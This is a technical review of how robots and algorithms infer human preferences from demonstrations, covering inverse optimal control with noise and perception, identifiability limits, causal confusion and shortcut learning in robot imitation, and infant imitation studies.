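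Suppose that in one step the person corrects half of the deviation they believe exists, and the movement noise has a variance of 0.25. From the movement so far, the algorithm estimates that the person believes the mug is about 2 centimetres too far right, and this estimate has a variance of 1. It then predicts that the mug will move 1 centimetre left, with a variance of 0.5² × 1 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The mug actually moves 2 centimetres left. The height of the predicted bell curve at that point is the factor for this step, and it counts for or against θ. The algorithm also revises its estimate of where the person thought the mug was. The correction was larger than expected, which suggests that they thought the mug was farther to the right, so the standard formula for updating a bell curve moves the estimate from 2 centimetres to 3 and halves its variance. The algorithm then predicts how the person's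 next observation will change where they think the mug is, and repeats the process.

When noise grows with the command, the resulting distribution is no longer a bell curve, so the exact calculation is impossible. The algorithm instead approximates the distribution with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. A search program then tries different values of θ until it finds the one that makes the recordings most probable.

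Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated arm movements with three unknown weights, which penalised effort and any velocity or acceleration left at the end of the reach. With 100 simulated reaches, the typical error in the weights was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. A version that ignored how noise grows with the command had an error of 1.766, and giving it the correct average amount of noise reduced the error only to 0.702. If these are natural logarithms, the three errors correspond to about 3%, a factor of six and a factor of two, respectively. The pattern of a person's noise therefore affects what their movements imply about their costs, so knowing the average amount of noise isn't enough.

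The method also worked well on simulated eye movements and on 2,000 randomly generated control problems. The only real recordings came from a rhesus monkey that reached outwards from a central point and held its hand at a target for a reward. Movements simulated with the inferred costs looked much like the monkey's. This similarity is weaker evidence than the simulation results, since nobody knows the monkey's true costs and several sets of weights might produce similar movements.

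In all these tests, the researchers also gave the algorithm the amount of noise in the movements and senses. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where scientists often have good models of both, but a household robot is unlikely to have a good model of how steady its user's hands are.

### Not caring and not seeing

Someone who can't see a deviation clearly may appear not to mind it. Suppose the mug's deviation and the error in the person's only glance at it each have a variance of 1. Their best estimate is half of the deviation they see. If they would correct half of a deviation they were sure about, they will on average correct only a quarter of the real one. An observer who assumed the person saw the deviation perfectly would infer that q/r is a third, when it is 1.

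*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to infer the noise in a person's movements and senses along with the costs. The extended method also works for nonlinear systems, such as a two-joint arm, by approximating them as linear near the recorded movement.

They compared it with a method that has no model of what the person can see, and that attributes some of the variation to random choice, much as the noisily rational model does. In each of four simulated tasks, they tried 100 combinations of costs and noise levels, with 50 movements for each. These were the median errors in the inferred values:

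| Task | Model with perception | Model without perception |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

Another simulation shows what goes wrong when a model leaves out perception. An agent has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side, and it sees its own position less accurately the farther it is from the light. The cost that Straub and colleagues inferred was

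(final distance from target)² + Σ[½(effort)² + c(distance from light)²].

A positive c means that the agent likes being near the light for its own sake. The simulated agents had c = 0, but they still went towards the light first to find out where they were, then turned back to the target. Both methods identified the target, but only the one with a model of perception correctly attributed the detour to poor visibility. The other inferred that the agents liked the light.

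The two explanations can be told apart because they predict different variation as well as different average paths. An agent that sees badly in the dark wanders more there, while one that only prefers the light may not. The distinction would also matter for a robot. If someone carries a mug past a lamp to see the table, a robot with a laser scanner does not need to make the same detour.

These results depend on the algorithm's model including the true cause of the behavior. The method without perception could not attribute movements to poor visibility because it had no way to represent it. Any other influence that a model leaves out, such as a habit, could also be mistaken for a cost. The simulated agents also followed the equations that the algorithm assumed, which real people may not do. Straub and colleagues expect more ambiguity as the number of unknown quantities increases.

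### Matching the average and the spread

Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, look for costs and noise levels that reproduce the mean and variance of the recorded movements. Their method is *bi-level*, meaning that one optimisation runs inside another. Given a guess at the costs and noise, the inner optimisation solves the control problem and computes the mean and variance at every moment. The outer optimisation compares these with the recordings and improves the guess, adjusting first the costs and then the noise.

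Matching only the mean and variance of position would not distinguish the shaky person from the steady one, at least once their deviations had settled. Karg and colleagues also match the mean and variance of velocity, which can distinguish the two people because the mug's movement from one step to the next has a variance of 1 for the shaky person and 0.4 for the steady one.

They tested the method on a simulated hand that moved 10 centimetres forwards and 10 centimetres sideways. They scored each match by the percentage of the pattern over time that the model reproduced. In the version where noise grew with the command, seven of the eight scores were at least 99.6%, and the other was 96.5%.

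Even so, six of the eight cost weights were wrong by 41% to 394%. One of the weights on stopping at the target was nearly five times its true value. The method's estimate of the noise that grows with the command was within 3% of the true value, but some of its estimates of sensory noise were hundreds of times too large. Karg and colleagues explain that people compensate for noisy observations when they estimate their position, so much of this noise doesn't show in their movements.

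Straub and colleagues estimated sensory noise more successfully. Their method uses the probability of each whole movement, including how a deviation at one moment relates to much earlier deviations, which the mean and variance leave out. However, they had only one unknown level of sensory noise, while Karg and colleagues had seven, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

In a simpler version of the simulation, the noise was the same size for every command. The method then recovered most of the relative weights within each direction of movement, but not the importance of one direction compared with the other. Forward and sideways movement did not affect each other in this version, so each had its own ratio of importance to effort and nothing linked the two.

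This seriously limits a robot's ability to rank features. Suppose q/r is 1 for the mug's distance from the laptop and 0.25 for its height above the table. Distance matters four times as much as height only if the person finds moving the mug sideways as tiring as lifting it. If lifting takes four times the effort, the two features matter equally. The robot needs independent information about effort, perhaps from a model of the human arm.

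*Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control* (Karg, Hess and colleagues, 2023) reduced the time needed for the same kind of simulation from about 20 hours to 37 minutes. The new method starts from many random guesses and improves the promising ones. This is necessary because most guesses lead to a mediocre fit that small changes cannot improve. In one test, only 692 of 20,000 guesses led to the best fit.

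Karg and colleagues also prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, the method finds the best fit if at least one starting point is close enough to it. But the best fit may not be unique. Multiplying all the cost weights by the same number gives an equally good fit, as with q and r in the mug example. Karg and colleagues tested both methods only in simulation, on data that followed their own model.

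### Fits to human reaching

*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) fitted cost functions to existing recordings of people pointing at a vertical bar from five starting postures. The cost was a weighted sum of seven candidates, including energy, hand speed, and joint acceleration. The weights could change during a movement because people's priorities may shift. For example, people often slow down near a target to hit it more accurately.

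The algorithm starts with small, equal weights and computes the movement that would be optimal under them. It then compares this attempt with the person's movement. If only these two movements were possible, a noisily rational person would choose the human one with probability

1/(1 + exp(−w·(Φ_attempt − Φ_human))),

where w contains the weights and Φ lists how much each movement costs on each of the seven candidates. To make the human movement more probable, the algorithm raises the weights of the costs on which its own attempt did worse than the person. It then computes a new attempt and compares again, so it needs very few recordings.

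Mehrdad and colleagues fitted the weights to one person's movements, ten per posture. With constant weights, the predicted joint angles differed from the real ones by 10.4 degrees on average. The error fell to 6.4 degrees when the weights could differ across six phases of the movement, and to 5.6 degrees with eight phases.

Increasing the number of adjustable values from 7 to 42 or 56 should give a closer fit anyway, so a better test is whether the weights predict other movements. The error was about 8 degrees on the same person's remaining movements and on those of a second person. The changing weights therefore seem to capture something general about reaching, although part of the improvement probably came from fitting peculiarities of the training movements.

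Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to 15 people in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The average error was 9.59 degrees with separate weights for each person and posture, compared with 15.44 degrees with constant weights from an earlier study of the same recordings.

The paper also tests a single set of changing weights for everybody, and reports that this reduces the error by 27% compared with the constant weights. That figure is based on an average error of 11.17 degrees, but the errors listed for the five postures average about 12.5 degrees, which would make the reduction roughly 20%. Another table gives 11.17 degrees as the error for one posture, so the average may be a copying mistake. The shared weights still had a lower average error than the constant ones for every posture, although they sometimes predicted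 the shoulder angle less accurately.

In both papers, the penalty on joint acceleration had the most influence, especially at the beginning and end of the reach. This could mean that people dislike sudden starts and stops. But people might also move smoothly because large motor commands add noise that would make them miss. The model contains no movement noise, so it would probably fit this caution as a penalty on acceleration. A robot with precise motors that used the same penalty would then move more cautiously than it needs to.

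In both papers, the researchers specified the person's goal, the horizontal position of the bar, as a fixed requirement, and the algorithm inferred only how people reached it. A robot watching someone carry coffee usually has to infer the goal as well.

### Candidate costs that overlap or miss the point

All of these methods need a list of candidate costs, and the list can be too long or too short. For example, three candidates might penalise the squared distance from points 30, 45 and 60 centimetres from a laptop, all 10 centimetres above the table. If a person's mug passes 45 centimetres from the laptop at that height, they may care only about the middle point or equally about the other two, and no number of identical passes would show which.

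If the mug passes 25 centimetres above the table instead, no choice of weights can explain it, because every mixture of the three candidates puts the ideal position 10 centimetres above the table. Even the best mixture is 15 centimetres off. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this gap for whole movements by finding the movement closest to the recording that some mixture of the candidates would make optimal. If even that movement is far from the recording, the researcher needs a different list of candidates.

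The exact gap is usually too hard to compute, so the method calculates upper and lower limits for it. A large lower limit is strong evidence that the list of candidates or the model of the body is incomplete or wrong. A small gap is less informative, because the wrong candidates can sometimes imitate the right ones.

In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) simulated a reach with a two-joint arm, added noise of between 0.1 and 10 degrees to the recorded angles, and tried to recover the weights of five candidate costs. At some noise levels, the method reproduced the true movement well but got the weights wrong. They attribute this to candidates that tend to rise and fall together, such as the velocity of the joints and their jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Shifting weight between such candidates hardly changes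 the best movement, so a little noise can determine which one receives more weight.

They used only one movement at a time and expect more would help. Their method was still much more robust than a popular shortcut, which checks how closely a recording satisfies the mathematical conditions for optimality without computing the optimal movement. Earlier studies had found that an error of just 0.1 degrees in the joint angles could make the shortcut return completely different weights. The new method was also 15 times faster than an ordinary bi-level method, taking about half a second per fit.

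Wrong weights may be harmless if the robot only needs to behave as the person would. For this reason, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, concentrate on recovering behaviour. They point out that an action of zero is optimal whether the cost of an action a is a² or a⁴, and leave to future work the question of when the cost itself can be identified. They prove that their estimate of the person's policy approaches the true one as the number of recordings grows and the method's approximations become finer.

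The proof assumes that the candidate costs are correct, that the researcher knows how actions affect the system, and that recordings can start from any possible state. The last assumption fails in many ordinary demonstrations. If the laptop is never near the colleague in the demonstrations, for instance, the guarantee doesn't cover what the robot will do when the laptop is near them.

### Preferences and irrationality

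Inverse optimal control also assumes that people act sensibly on their preferences, apart from noise. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann challenged this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, which many different pairs of reward function and planner produce.

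Someone who always steers a mug safely around a laptop may want to protect the laptop and be good at it. They may instead want to drench the laptop but always choose the worst way to do so. Or they may want nothing and just have a fixed habit of moving this way. In the equation for the mug, a person whose q and r have the opposite signs, and who always picks the worst action, corrects exactly the same fraction k.

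Moving the laptop or the colleague can separate two objectives if one assumes that the person is rational. But these three explanations predict the same behaviour for every arrangement of the table, so moving things cannot tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The perverse planner is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, and a habit with no preferences behind it can be simpler than a realistic account of human wants and mistakes. They conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about what counts as a person's preferences, and cannot get these from behaviour alone.

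One reply is that such assumptions are easy to justify. Nobody seriously doubts that people who carry coffee carefully are trying not to spill it. People also tell each other what they want, and experimenters can give them a goal and watch what they do. If participants agree to reach for a target and correct their errors more firmly when it is narrow than when it is wide, it is natural to conclude that the corrections serve the goal. This conclusion assumes that the participants wanted to follow the instructions, which supports Armstrong and Mindermann's formal point. But the assumption is modest, and with it researchers can study how people plan when their goal is known and apply the results when it isn't.

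Another reply is to let a program learn the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness. Their program still needed a starting point, such as some tasks with known rewards or an assumption that the demonstrators were close to optimal. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that imitated the planner was imprecise enough to cancel out the benefit.

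Small errors in planning are a more practical concern than perverse planners. A person who cares as much about the mug's position as about effort should correct half of each deviation, but they will correct only a third if they believe corrections are twice as tiring as they are. The robot would then infer that they care half as much about the position as they do. People also correct some deviations that don't affect their goal, and the robot would interpret those corrections as a preference.

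### Regulating the temperature of a room

The same mathematics applies to tasks that don't involve arm movements. For a learner to infer how much a person cares about a feature from their corrections, something must disturb the feature, the person must be able to correct it, and correcting it must take effort. A simple version of temperature control, one of Wang and colleagues' test problems, shows what each condition does.

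A caretaker might adjust the heating in an office by hand every hour while a program records the room and the settings. The weather keeps pushing the temperature away from 20 degrees, so the records contain many deviations and the caretaker's responses to them. The lighting never changes, so the records would look the same whether the caretaker needed bright light or had never thought about it. Varying the starting conditions could make up for the missing disturbance, for example by dimming the lights before the caretaker arrives.

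The humidity does change, but the office has no humidifier, so the caretaker never corrects it, however unpleasant the dry air may be. The caretaker also can't correct the temperature on hot days, because a heater cannot cool the room. A program that didn't account for this would infer that the caretaker minds cold but not heat.

If heating were free and the dial took no effort to turn, r would be zero and the caretaker would correct the whole deviation every time, since k = q/(q + 0) = 1. A slight preference for 20 degrees would produce the same corrections as a strong one, so the program could infer that the caretaker cared about the temperature, but not how much.

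The heating bill gives the program the price of a correction in known units, which recordings of arm movements usually lack. Suppose a correction of u degrees costs 0.20u² euros and the caretaker corrects half of each deviation. In the one-step model, q then equals r, so the caretaker considers being one degree off as bad as losing 20 cents. The program could compare this with other preferences measured in money, and so rank features even when they take different kinds of effort to correct.

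A change in price would also test the model. If the price of heating doubles, r becomes 0.40 and the caretaker should correct only 0.20/(0.20 + 0.40), or a third, of each deviation. If they still correct half, the model is wrong about them, perhaps because they set the dial by habit or because someone else pays the bill.

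## When learners rely on features the demonstrator ignored

Methods that infer what a person cares about usually begin with a short list of candidate features, such as distance from a laptop or the temperature of a room. Many robots now learn by behaviour cloning directly from camera images, without such a list, so anything in the image can affect what they do. If something irrelevant tends to appear when a certain action is right, the robot may come to rely on it.

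### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this problem with a driving example. Two neural networks learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

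This is *causal confusion*, in which a learner relies on a feature that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. The usual test is how well the learner predicts the actions in recordings it hasn't seen. This test doesn't reveal causal confusion, because the light and the braking occur together in those recordings too. A learner with more information can even do better on the test but worse at the task. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two policies learned to drive in a realistic video game, and only one had access to the car's past positions.

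| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the demonstrator (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely between runs, so this experiment alone is not conclusive. But de Haan and colleagues found the same effect in several simulated tasks when they added the previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, for example, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. The policy trained with the number predicted the demonstrations better than the one trained without it, but played worse.

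One remedy is to learn many policies and then find out which one works. With n features, each of which may or may not influence the demonstrator, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. A single network learns a policy for every set. During training, the program blanks out a random selection of features and gives the network a list of the missing ones.

In the mug example, the features might be the laptop's position, the lamp's position and the arm's previous movement, which makes eight policies, one for each combination of features. The robot tries some of them on a rearranged table, and a person rates each attempt. If the policies that use the lamp tend to do badly, the program lowers the lamp's score and tries more policies that don't use it. Alternatively, the robot can ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the policies' actions differ most.

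In two simple simulated tasks, this method found the right features after a few dozen attempts. It also worked in video games where the program had compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, even though 30 features allow about a billion possible sets of causes. Asking the demonstrator didn't work in these games. The method assumes that each number describes a separate thing, and it did worse when de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the features together. It also requires letting the robot act on wrong ideas, which is harder to do on a real road than in a video game like Pong.

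### Policies that repeat their last action

Learners are especially prone to rely on the demonstrator's previous action, because people seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 40 seconds and then drives for 20, while a camera takes ten pictures a second. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver in all but one of the 600 pictures, but if it controlled the car, it would never leave the light.

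Wen and colleagues expect this problem when successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can work out the previous action, for instance by comparing two successive images. To test this, they trained policies for six simulated robots and measured how well the last nine actions predicted the next one. For all six, the cloned policy was more predictable than the expert it learned from. Its prediction error was about a third of the expert's for a running robot called HalfCheetah, and about a fortieth for a humanoid. Some of the HalfCheetah policies never started moving.

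Hiding all information about the previous action would also cause trouble, since each action in a smooth movement continues from the last. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to guess the previous action from the first network's internal representation, and trained the first network to make this difficult. They also gave the second network the correct present action, so the training pushed the first network to discard only the extra information that made copying possible, not what the two actions had in common. This remedy needs no trial runs, but it works only if researchers already know which feature is causing the problem.

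### Variation in the surroundings

A person can show indifference to something only if it changes separately from the things they care about. If a laptop and a lamp always stand on the same tray, for example, a mug that keeps a constant distance from one also keeps a constant distance from the other, so even a learner that compares reference frames can't tell which one the person cares about.

If the objects sometimes move separately, the problem becomes one of quantity. In a simple model, the mug's position is a weighted sum of the positions of the laptop and the lamp, plus random error. The variance of the estimated weight on the laptop is then proportional to

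1/(n(1 − ρ²)),

where n is the number of demonstrations and ρ is the correlation between the two objects' positions. With a correlation of 0.9, the robot needs about five times as many demonstrations as it would if the objects moved independently. With 0.99 it needs about 50 times as many, and with 1 no number is enough. A few trips on which somebody moves only the lamp would be worth more than a thousand with the tray.

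The same thing can happen with the order of steps in a task. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that learned to pack a fast-food order. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one before the fries, so whenever one burger remained, the fries came next. In tests that varied the scene, the robots skipped the burger and went straight for the fries. A person would probably have understood that the number of burgers left was not a signal, but nothing in the recordings ruled out that it was.

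### Shortcuts in large robot datasets

These coincidences can persist even in large datasets. *Vision-language-action models* are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and some learn from more than a million recordings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection that combines recordings from many sources. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

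Xing and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the way researchers assemble these collections. Each part comes from a particular setting, with its own camera positions and its own few tasks. The background can therefore reveal which part a scene resembles, and so which task is likely. To prevent this, the relevant features u (such as the object and the instruction) must be independent of the irrelevant ones v (such as the viewpoint):

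p(u, v) = p(u)p(v).

For two equally large parts that share no objects or viewpoints, they measure the dependence between u and v on a scale from 0 to 1 and find that it equals

4/(C + 4).

C is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the objects and of the viewpoints within each part. With one object and one viewpoint in each part, C is 0 and the dependence is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the object. With four objects and four viewpoints in each part, all equally common, C is 8 and the dependence falls to a third, but the viewpoint still shows which part a recording came from, which rules out half of the objects.

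Sharing objects and viewpoints between the parts helps more. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on the dependence, a limit that reaches zero when the parts share everything. This limit can't hold in general as stated, because how often each part uses each object and viewpoint also matters. Suppose two laboratories both film cups and bowls from the left and the right. One films cups 90% of the time and uses the left camera 90% of the time, and the other does each 10% of the time. An image from the left camera then shows a cup 82% of the time, so a policy could still use the camera position as a shortcut.

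In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained policies on data that paired each range of viewpoints with certain object positions, then tested them with the pairs swapped. Policies generally relied less on the viewpoint when each part of the training data was more varied and the parts were more alike. But extra variety hurt performance when it also linked viewpoint to task. When the number of viewpoints increased from 2 to 10 and each task had its own viewpoint, the success rate on the swapped pairs fell to zero.

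Xing and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to handle two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. The arm was controlled by π₀, a vision-language-action model already trained on many other recordings. When they swapped the viewpoints, the arm succeeded only 20% of the time and often handled the wrong object. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the success rate to 75%. When they instead used software to generate images from the missing viewpoints, it rose to 55%.

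The effect of the third object is surprising, because the new recordings still didn't show either of the original objects from its missing viewpoint. They would also fit a policy that followed instructions only for the third object and relied on the viewpoint for the other two. The network evidently learned the simpler rule of following instructions for every object, which happened to be right. Such recordings are easy to add, but someone first has to suspect that the viewpoint is a problem.

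### Lookalike objects and ignored instructions

A robot can also learn a movement well without learning which object it is for. In *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a widely used cloning method learned to pick up an object and put it in a container from 100 demonstrations on a tidy table. The container stayed in the same place in one task and moved in the other. The policies succeeded at least 98% of the time on a tidy table. When several extra objects and containers were in view, some matching the right ones in colour or shape, success fell to 39.5% in the first task and 14.0% in the second.

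The robot mostly failed by choosing the wrong object or container. With three other objects of the same colour on the table, it picked up the right one only 39% of the time. When it did, it nearly always finished the task. Extra containers of the same shape hardly affected picking, but cut correct placement to 34%. A demonstrator working at an otherwise empty table never has to choose between similar objects, so the recordings don't show whether colour, shape or something else identifies the right one.

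Chavan and colleagues then pasted pictures of other objects into the training images. This raised success to 100% in the first task and 64% in the second. A version that also received pictures of the target and learned where to look reached 94.5% and 88.5%. On a real robot arm, the original policy failed all 40 attempts with distractors, while this version succeeded in 25.

The policy trained only on the pasted images was the least affected by distractors, judging by its internal activity, but it was worse at finding a container that moved. It seems to have kept less information about where the container was. Teaching a robot to ignore irrelevant things is therefore not enough if it also loses track of relevant ones, although this comparison shows only a correlation.

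*A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) reviews evidence that vision-language-action models also often ignore the instruction when the scene alone is enough to determine the task. This is reasonable to learn from recordings that pair each scene with only one instruction. *CofactVLA* (2026) tries to correct it during training by comparing the model's processing with and without the instruction and suppressing what the scene contributes by itself. On real robots, this raised the success rate in unfamiliar conditions by 52 percentage points.

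### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Policies can take shortcuts even when the recordings contain enough information to rule them out. In *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a robot learned to take a book off a shelf. It could pull the book out horizontally if the book stood alone, but had to pull vertically if a second book lay on top, so that the second book didn't fall. The 120 demonstrations were unevenly divided between two backgrounds.

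| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

Whether there is a book on top predicts the right movement in all 120 demonstrations, while the background predicts it in only 100, because 20 of the vertical pulls have a white background. But a policy trained on all 120 often pulled horizontally when the background was white, whether or not there was a book on top. It succeeded in only 44% of 25 tests with a white background.

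Agia and colleagues improved the policy by removing half of the demonstrations. Their method first has the robot attempt the task and records which attempts succeed. It then uses an *influence function*, which estimates how a small change in the weight of one demonstration would change the trained policy. A demonstration gains points if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely and loses points if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely. The method then trains a new policy on the demonstrations with the most points.

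Here it removed many of the horizontal pulls with a white background, and success rose to 84%. With 25 tests for each policy, chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Two other methods, which selected for consistency, hardly helped. They kept the horizontal pulls, which varied less because they were easier. The same thing happened when the robot had to put a box under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations involved sliding the box, and the rest involved picking it up. Sliding was also easier and more consistent, but it failed every time after the experimenters changed how the weight was distributed inside the box. Selecting by influence raised success from zero to at least 84%, while the methods that selected for consistency kept too many of the sliding demonstrations.

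Selection by influence assumes that someone can test the robot in conditions where the shortcut fails and tell success from failure. The dataset must also already contain the useful examples. Without the 20 vertical pulls in front of a white background, the background would have predicted the movement perfectly, and removing demonstrations could not have changed that.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing time for large models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced it from about 8,000 GPU hours to 26 for a vision-language-action model trained on 50 tasks. On six tasks with real robots, the model succeeded 68% of the time when trained on the best two-thirds of the demonstrations, compared with 60% when trained on all of them and 50% on a random two-thirds. Selecting demonstrations can therefore improve large models, but the gain could come from removing poor demonstrations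 as well as misleading ones.

### Making the robot ignore a feature

A program can remove features instead of demonstrations. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, do this by controlling how each demonstration starts. Suppose somebody places the laptop and the lamp at random, independently of each other, before every trip. If the lamp's starting position has no statistical relation to how the person then moves, the program hides the lamp from the robot. If the two starting positions were related, the lamp's position would also predict the person's movements, and the program would keep the lamp as a precaution.

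Pfrommer and colleagues prove that their method never hides a feature that influences the demonstrator if several assumptions hold. The program must separate the lamp from the rest of the image, the demonstrator must respond to the same things throughout the task, and the statistical tests must detect every real relation. With only a few demonstrations, a test could easily miss a weak relation, and the method would then hide an important feature. Pfrommer and colleagues applied the method only to balancing a pole on a cart and to reaching with a simple simulated arm. But unlike the method of de Haan and colleagues, it doesn't require the robot to try bad policies.

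Another approach is to train the network to represent a scene the same way regardless of irrelevant features. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered the viewpoint, room appearance or image quality of recordings. They trained one network to represent all versions of a recording similarly, and trained the robot's policy to predict these representations for the next few moments. When they swapped the viewpoints of two groups of tasks, an ordinary policy never succeeded and usually did a task from the wrong group. Their policy succeeded 58% of the time and rarely made that mistake.

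On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered scenes, the new policy averaged 69% across four kinds of visual change, compared with 58% for the best competitor. Its advantage came from camera changes and image noise, while the competitor did better with new backgrounds (94% against 70%) and new lighting (77% against 69%). *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has since reached 99.6% on selected LIBERO-Plus tasks with changes only to its prompt.

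Training for invariance requires researchers to know which features are irrelevant. It is usually safe to ignore the camera's position, but less safe to ignore the lighting. Someone might carry a mug more slowly in a dark room because they can't see the edge of the table, and a robot with an ordinary camera should probably slow down too. If its training had removed all information about brightness, it couldn't learn to do this.

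### Causal confusion or a change of conditions

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that most of these failures are examples of *covariate shift* rather than errors about causes. Covariate shift means that the situations the learner meets in use differ from those in its training data. In driving, the learner's own actions create the shift. If it brakes by mistake, its previous action is now braking, which it has learned to follow with more braking, so the car stays where it is.

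One such mistake can lead to others. Suppose a policy makes the wrong choice 1% of the time in situations like those in the demonstrations, and the task has 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later situations, the policy would average one mistake per attempt. But if the first mistake takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, it may get every later step wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps.

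Spencer and colleagues point out that in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the learner could see everything that influenced the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning would therefore learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the demonstrator's policy. They attribute the failures to too little data or too limited a network. They found that ordinary behaviour cloning did very well on several standard benchmarks, and concluded that these were too easy to show the real problem. They accept that hidden causes are different. If a driver brakes because of a horn that the robot can't hear, even unlimited recordings may teach it the wrong rule.

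The bookshelf experiment fits this account well, since the policy didn't reliably learn the right answer even though the recordings contained it. The case of the laptop and lamp on a tray doesn't fit, because the data never include situations where the two move separately. The proof about unlimited data therefore doesn't apply to that case, even though nothing is hidden from the robot.

The two accounts also lead to different remedies. Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator to see which situations it gets into, then giving more weight to demonstrations of those situations. This requires an accurate simulator and a demonstrator who has been in each of them at least occasionally. De Haan and colleagues look for inputs to remove, which requires a way to test those inputs.

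Guo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, whatever it is called, and describe a case that they say no amount of data can fix. A large model proposes a movement, and a small network learns to correct it from examples of a human operator taking over. If the model proposes 5 centimetres to the right and the operator moves 3, the correct output is −2. A network that receives the model's proposal as an input can subtract the 5, but it must still infer the 3 from the images. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to learning the operator's whole movement from scratch, so the large model's knowledge is not used.

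The proof shows that the two learning problems are the same, but the network could still learn the operator's movements from enough corrections in enough situations. The practical difficulty is therefore again a shortage of data, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. An operator can provide only so many corrections, and Guo and colleagues' solution is not to show the small network what the large model proposed. With two hours of human data, their system raised a robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket from 10% to 53%.

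## How children and teachers separate intended from incidental actions

Children also learn from demonstrations in which nobody points out which parts matter, and they start copying selectively before they can ask questions. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), 20 infants watched an adult perform two-step actions that made something interesting happen. The adult marked some actions as deliberate by saying "There!" and others as accidental by saying "Woops!" On their turn, the infants copied almost twice as many deliberate actions as accidental ones. They may have understood what the adult meant to do, or they may only have known that "Woops!" signals something bad.

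Infants also take account of where an action leads. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello describe an adult who made a toy mouse hop across a mat. If the adult finished by putting the mouse in a toy house, infants usually put it in the house without making it hop. If there was no house, they copied the hopping. The hopping was the same in both cases, so a learner that looked only at the movement could not have told them apart.

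### Turning on a lamp with the forehead

In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff found that most 14-month-olds who had seen an adult switch on a lamp with his forehead later tried it themselves, although using a hand is easier. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the experiment in 2002 with an adult who pretended to be cold and either held a blanket closed with both hands or let it hang from her shoulders, leaving her hands free. Infants copied the head touch much more often when her hands were free. Gergely and colleagues called this *rational imitation*. An adult whose hands were free presumably had a reason for using her head, while one whose hands were occupied used it because she couldn't use her hands. Carpenter and Call's example of a man who pushes a lever with his foot because his arms are broken follows the same logic.

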